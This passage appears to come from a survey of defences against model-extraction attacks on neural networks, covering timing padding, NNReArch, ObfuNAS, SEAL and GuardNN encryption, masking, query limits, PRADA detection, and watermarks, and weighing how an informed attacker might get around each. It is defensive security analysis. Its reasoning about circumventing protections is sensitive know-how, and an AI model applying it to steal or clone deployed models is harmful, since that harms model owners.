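Another option is to add useless computation to the victim model. *A Model Extraction Attack on Deep Neural Networks Running on GPUs* (O'Brien Weiss, 2023), a thesis on EZClone, reports that doing this carefully lowered the attack's success rate. Suppose one network spends 4 milliseconds in the convolution kernel and another spends 7. Adding 3 milliseconds of unnecessary convolutions to the first makes their convolution times match, but it also delays every answer.

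An attacker who knows about the dummy work may be able to correct for it. If the software always adds the same amount, the attacker can profile the candidate networks again with the dummy work included. EZClone needs only one profile of about 45 seconds per architecture, so profiling 36 candidates would take less than half an hour. Random amounts would be harder to correct for, but the attacker could average them over many runs.

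### Reshaping the computation

A compiler can divide the same layer into blocks in many ways. The result of the computation doesn't change, but the trace does. Luo, Duan and colleagues (2022), in *NNReArch*, used this freedom to disguise networks on an open-source accelerator. In its electromagnetic trace, a convolutional layer appears as a series of bursts, each followed by a pause. The length of the layer is

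$$M \times (N w + S),$$

where $M$ is the number of bursts, $N$ the number of spikes in each burst, $w$ the width of a spike and $S$ the length of a pause. The accelerator processes 16 input channels at a time. If the compiler splits the $D_{\text{in}}$ input channels into $b$ blocks, then

$$N = \frac{D_{\text{in}}}{16\,b}.$$

A layer with 256 input channels in two blocks and a layer with 128 channels in one block each produce eight spikes per burst, so the attacker can't determine the number of channels from the spikes alone.

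Ordinary compiler optimisation loses much of this protection because it reuses the fastest settings for every identical layer. An attacker who has worked out one layer can then try the same settings on the next. NNReArch's "balance mode" gives identical layers different settings of nearly equal speed. For VGG-19, Luo and colleagues calculate that this increases the number of combinations of layer sizes and compiler settings an attacker would have to search from 62,559 to 169,712, a factor of 2.71. The network's convolutional layers ran 3.06% more slowly.

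They did not run an attack to test this. The number of combinations is also small, because the attacker can work through the layers one at a time, so the possibilities for each layer add up instead of multiplying. If comparing one predicted trace with the measured one took a millisecond, the attacker could check all 169,712 combinations in less than three minutes.

The "secure mode" makes some layers' traces look like those of others. A layer with 256 input and output channels on a 14 by 14 image needs as many multiplications as one with 128 channels on a 28 by 28 image. With suitable compiler settings, the two layers' traces differed only in the pauses. Luo and colleagues made them indistinguishable by adding about 0.35 milliseconds to each pause of the first layer. For VGG-19, they disguised eight of the 16 convolutional layers, which increased the running time by 15.4%.

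An attacker who knows about NNReArch might recognise some of these disguises. For example, one of the imitated layers turns a 56 by 56 input into a 112 by 112 output, and the convolutional layers of an image classifier hardly ever enlarge an image. The attacker could then add to the candidate set every ordinary layer with the same number of multiplications. The disguise would make the attack more laborious but might not stop it.

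### Architectures that train badly

A hybrid attacker does not need the correct architecture if the wrong one trains just as well. *ObfuNAS* (Zhou, Ren and Xu, 2022) gives an extreme example, in which a victim network with 77.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10 is disguised as a very different architecture. Training the false architecture would give the attacker a better network, with 93.02% accuracy.

ObfuNAS therefore judges a disguise by how accurate it becomes when the attacker trains it. If $\Omega$ is the set of possible disguises and $\tau$ the maximum number of arithmetic operations that the owner accepts, it looks for

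$$m^* = \arg\min_{m \in \Omega}\ \text{Accuracy}(m) \qquad \text{with} \qquad \text{Operations}(m) < \tau.$$

Here $\text{Accuracy}(m)$ is the accuracy of disguise $m$ after the attacker has trained it from scratch. An evolutionary algorithm searches for the minimum by repeatedly altering the most promising disguises.

The disguised network must produce exactly the same outputs as the original. ObfuNAS achieves this by adding parts that have no effect with the right weights, such as a layer that passes on its input unchanged or a shortcut whose values the network multiplies by zero. It can also replace a layer that averages nine neighbouring values with a convolution whose nine weights are all 1/9. The owner can set these weights directly, but an attacker who has only the architecture must learn them.

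An added shortcut can make learning harder because it links layers that were previously independent. Suppose two layers with one weight each process the same input, so that $y = w_1x + w_2x$. The derivative of $y$ with respect to $w_1$ is $x$. If a shortcut also feeds the first layer's output into the second, then

$$y = w_1x + w_2(w_1x + x), \qquad \frac{\partial y}{\partial w_1} = x + w_2x.$$

The right change to $w_1$ now depends on $w_2$, which is changing at the same time.

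Zhou and colleagues assume that the attacker recovers the disguised architecture perfectly, has similar training data and trains as skilfully as the owner. The table gives their results for CIFAR-10. NeurObfuscator, an earlier defence, tries to make the visible architecture as different as possible from the real one. They left out two of its techniques that do not change the architecture.

| Victim | Victim's accuracy | Attacker's accuracy, ObfuNAS | Extra operations, ObfuNAS | Attacker's accuracy, NeurObfuscator |
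|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAS-Bench-101, first | 84.61% | 82.65% | 0% | 87.11% |
| NAS-Bench-101, second | 89.63% | 87.02% | 14% | 91.73% |
| NAS-Bench-101, third | 93.67% | 92.94% | 0% | 93.53% |
| NAS-Bench-301, first | 92.86% | 91.74% | 50% | 92.87% |
| NAS-Bench-301, second | 93.81% | 92.46% | 47% | 93.76% |
| NAS-Bench-301, third | 94.46% | 93.14% | 31% | 94.41% |
| NAS-Bench-301, fourth | 94.69% | 93.68% | 20% | 95.65% |

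ObfuNAS lowers the attacker's accuracy by 0.7 to 2.6 percentage points on networks from NAS-Bench-101 and NAS-Bench-301. The NAS-Bench-101 accuracies come from networks that researchers trained, but those for NAS-Bench-301 are predictions by another model. ObfuNAS hardly worked on eight ImageNet classifiers, where the attacker's accuracy changed by between −0.37 and +0.16 points while the number of operations rose by 12% to 39%.

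Zhou and colleagues argue that a loss of even one point makes stealing the architecture meaningless. That may be true for someone who wants a record-breaking design, but an attacker who wants a good classifier can compare the leaked architecture with a standard network and keep the better one. The experiments don't measure how ObfuNAS affects fidelity or transfer attacks. They also leave out training on the victim's answers, which a hybrid attacker would often do.

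Zhou and colleagues also did not test an attacker who tries to remove the disguise. The repeated unit of a NAS-Bench-101 network has at most nine connections. An attacker who suspected all of them could try leaving out each combination, which would mean training at most $2^9 = 512$ architectures. Many of these would not be valid networks, and the attacker would have to test for unnecessary layers separately. This is a lot of training, but no more than Cache Telepathy required for ResNet-50.

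### Encrypting the memory

An attacker who can read the connection between a chip and its memory may obtain the weights as well as the architecture. Encryption prevents this, but it is slow. Zuo, Hua and colleagues point out in *SEALing Neural Network Models in Encrypted Deep Learning Accelerators* that a GPU may exchange more than 160 gigabytes per second with its memory, while a typical encryption circuit handles about eight. In their simulations of an older Nvidia GPU with six such circuits, encrypting everything increased the time per answer by 39% to 60%.

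SEAL encrypts only about half of the weights in most layers, choosing the groups with the largest absolute values because these have the most influence on the output. It also encrypts the inputs to these weights, because an attacker who saw an input of 2 and an output of 6 could otherwise work out that the weight was 3. SEAL completely encrypts the first two convolutional layers, the last convolutional layer and the final fully connected layer. It reduced the time per answer by 26% to 28% compared with full encryption. By these figures, it would add at most about 18% to the time of an unencrypted GPU.

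Zuo and colleagues tested SEAL against a hybrid attack. Their attacker knew the architecture from a side channel, had 5,000 CIFAR-10 images and used Jacobian-based augmentation to make 40,000 queries. With all the weights encrypted, the attacker's substitutes reached about 75% accuracy on average, compared with about 94% for a complete copy. Only about 20% of the targeted adversarial examples made with these substitutes fooled the victim. Encrypting half the weights gave practically the same protection, but when SEAL encrypted only 20%, the substitutes' accuracy rose to 80%.

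Zuo and colleagues also considered an attacker who understands the defence and so knows that the hidden groups of weights must be larger than the visible ones. Using this information during training did not improve the substitute. In the main test, however, the attacker never changed the visible weights, and Zuo and colleagues suspect that this may have made the substitute worse. Letting those weights change near the end of training, much as DeepSteal lifts its limits, might have strengthened the attack on SEAL.

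Query-only attacks can also exceed the 75% accuracy. The diffusion-model attack of Shi and colleagues did so with an eighth of the queries, though against a different network. SEAL can make partial encryption about as safe as full encryption, but neither form of encryption prevents an attacker from training a substitute on the victim model's outputs.

*GuardNN* (Hua, Umar and colleagues, 2020) also reduces the slowdown from encryption. To encrypt data safely, a chip normally needs a version number for each piece of data, and reading these numbers from memory takes time. A neural network accelerator reads and writes in a predictable order, so GuardNN can calculate the numbers on the chip instead. Hua and colleagues report a slowdown of less than 2%, compared with about 30% for general-purpose protection. The design assumes an attacker who controls the rest of the computer and can read everything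 that leaves the accelerator.

GuardNN encrypts the weights and data but treats the architecture as public. Memory addresses stay visible, and DeepSniffer can find the connections between layers from these alone. The times at which the accelerator reads and writes are also visible, but Hua and colleagues, who designed GuardNN, argue that these times do not depend on the weights, provided that the accelerator does not skip unnecessary calculations while it runs. They exclude power consumption and electromagnetic emissions from their threat model.

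Hiding the addresses would require further measures, such as a defence cited by Zhou and colleagues that shuffles data in memory, randomises its location and adds dummy accesses. This defence could interfere with DeepSniffer, but an attacker could still measure power consumption or response times.

### Masking the arithmetic

Encryption protects weights on their way to the chip, but the chip must decrypt them before using them. An attacker can then try to infer the weights from the chip's power consumption or emissions. Masking, a technique from cryptography, makes these measurements harder to interpret by mixing random numbers into the calculation.

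Suppose a neuron in a binarised network has the weights +1 and −1 and receives the inputs 5 and 3 in its first layer. Its sum is $5 - 3 = 2$. A masked chip chooses two random numbers, say 7 and −4, and subtracts them from the inputs, which gives −2 and 7. It then applies the weights to both pairs:

$$(-2) - 7 = -9, \qquad 7 - (-4) = 11, \qquad -9 + 11 = 2.$$

Random numbers that change with every run make the chip produce different intermediate sums even for the same input. An attacker trying to predict the power consumption for each possible weight therefore no longer knows which numbers the chip is processing.

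This part still requires only additions and subtractions, though twice as many as before. The next step is harder because the network has to determine whether the total is positive or negative. Adding the two sums, −9 and 11, would expose the total that the mask was supposed to hide, so the chip needs extra circuits or time to find the sign another way. An attacker may also get around a simple mask by combining measurements of both sums.

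Masking would make it harder to read weights from power traces, as Qaiss and colleagues did in simulated attacks. Masking the ReLU layers could also obstruct Coqueret and colleagues' method, which depends on seeing whether a neuron is on or off. But a masked layer still has a particular size and running time, so masking alone would probably not stop DeepEM, which needs to recover only the architecture from the emissions.

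### Query limits and detection

A provider can limit how many queries each customer sends. With a limit of 1,000 per day, CloudLeak would need three days for the 2,550 queries in its flower test, and Knockoff Nets would need 60 days for its 60,000. An attacker with 60 accounts could send those 60,000 queries in a day. The campaign that Anthropic reported in February 2026 averaged about 670 exchanges per account, which many honest customers would exceed.

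Providers can also look for suspicious patterns. *PRADA* measures how far each new input is from the nearest earlier input that the victim assigned to the same class. For ordinary inputs, these distances roughly follow a bell curve. Jacobian-based augmentation produces a different pattern, because it changes every pixel by the same amount. On a digit image with 784 pixels, a step of 0.1 per pixel moves the image by

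$$0.1 \times \sqrt{784} = 2.8.$$

If hundreds of an account's queries are each 2.8 away from an earlier query, the distances no longer form a bell curve. An attacker who knows the defender checks for this could vary the step size, mix in ordinary photographs or divide the queries between accounts. Knockoff Nets sends only photographs, so its distances may form a bell curve without any such changes.

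A detector of this kind needs enough queries to recognise a pattern. The attack of Shukla and colleagues provides few, because it identifies a public architecture from 15 queries. Ten of these are used only to measure the response time and could be ordinary photographs. A more sensitive detector would soon flag honest customers. If a service has 100,000 customers and one attacker, a test that wrongly flags 0.1% of accounts produces about 100 false alarms for every real one.

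A provider could make the timing less useful by holding back every answer until a fixed time has passed, such as 100 milliseconds. The attacker would then have to distinguish all the candidate architectures by their answers. The fixed time must be the same for every architecture, so the fastest networks lose the most speed.

### Less informative answers

Returning less information makes each query less useful to an attacker, but the effect depends on how much the provider removes. Orekondy and colleagues found that rounding the probabilities to two decimal places barely affected their substitute, whereas returning only hard labels made it clearly less accurate. Hard labels also remove information that honest customers may need, for instance to send uncertain cases to a person.

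A provider can alter the probabilities instead of removing them, leaving the most likely class unchanged. An answer of 0.51 for cat and 0.49 for dog might become 0.90 and 0.10. This misleads an attacker who trains on the probabilities. But an attacker who knows about the defence can ignore them and use only the predicted class, so altering the probabilities can't offer more protection than returning hard labels. For more protection, the provider would have to give some customers wrong predictions.

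Hard labels would also block the identification attack of Shukla and colleagues, which needs the five highest probabilities. The attacker could switch to the fingerprinting method of Chen and colleagues, which uses only labels, but it needs more queries and would be easier to notice.

Restrictions have had a larger effect on attacks against language models. OpenAI and Google restricted the features that Carlini and colleagues had used to find a model's width. Ellis and colleagues later developed a method that works without those features, but it is far more expensive and less accurate. Anthropic's figures for hiding Claude's reasoning also suggest that restrictions can work, although they are the company's own.

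Adversarial training is not a defence against extraction, since it generally made the victims of Khaled and colleagues easier to copy.

### Watermarks

A watermark doesn't prevent theft, but it may help the owner prove it. The owner trains the victim to give unusual answers to a secret set of inputs. If someone else's model gives the same answers, it may be a copy. Suppose there are 20 secret inputs and an unrelated model has a 10% chance of giving the owner's chosen answer to each. The chance that it matches at least ten of them is

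$$\sum_{k=10}^{20} \binom{20}{k}\, 0.1^k\, 0.9^{20-k} \approx 0.000007.$$

However, a substitute learns only from the attacker's queries, which may never include anything similar to the secret inputs. The watermark therefore also has to influence the victim's answers to ordinary inputs. An attacker who knows this could try to remove the watermark by training the substitute further on correctly labelled data.

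Watermarks also don't help against some attacks that a leak makes possible. An attacker who steals only the architecture and trains it on other data copies none of the victim's answers. An attacker who wants to make adversarial examples can keep the substitute private, so the owner cannot test it for the watermark.

### When the attacker has the device

Query defences are weakest on devices the attacker owns, where physical side channels are also easiest to measure. A car camera that classifies 30 images per second processes 60,000 images, the query budget in Knockoff Nets, in about 33 minutes of normal driving. A query limit low enough to stop the attack would also stop the product from working. The device could run an attack detector, but the attacker could disconnect the device from the network or reset it.

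Query defences do not affect DeepSteal, because it trains without the victim model's outputs. Encrypting the memory should be more effective, because the attacker would then recover bits of the encrypted data instead of the weights.

Hiding the architecture offers only partial protection. In ModelSpy's CIFAR-10 test, perfect concealment might have lowered the attack's success rate by about 16 percentage points on average, but 38% of the adversarial examples would still have worked. The drop could be much larger for victim models with unusual designs.

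An owner whose network runs on customers' devices should probably protect the weights first, since an attacker who obtains them does not need to train a substitute. For a network in a data centre, closing the profiler and other shared measurements to ordinary users has few drawbacks, and the provider can then concentrate on protecting the network's answers to queries. In both cases, the defences need to be tested together. The attacker in SEAL's experiments could send 40,000 queries without meeting a limit or a detector, so the results do not show how much encryption and query defences would achieve together.
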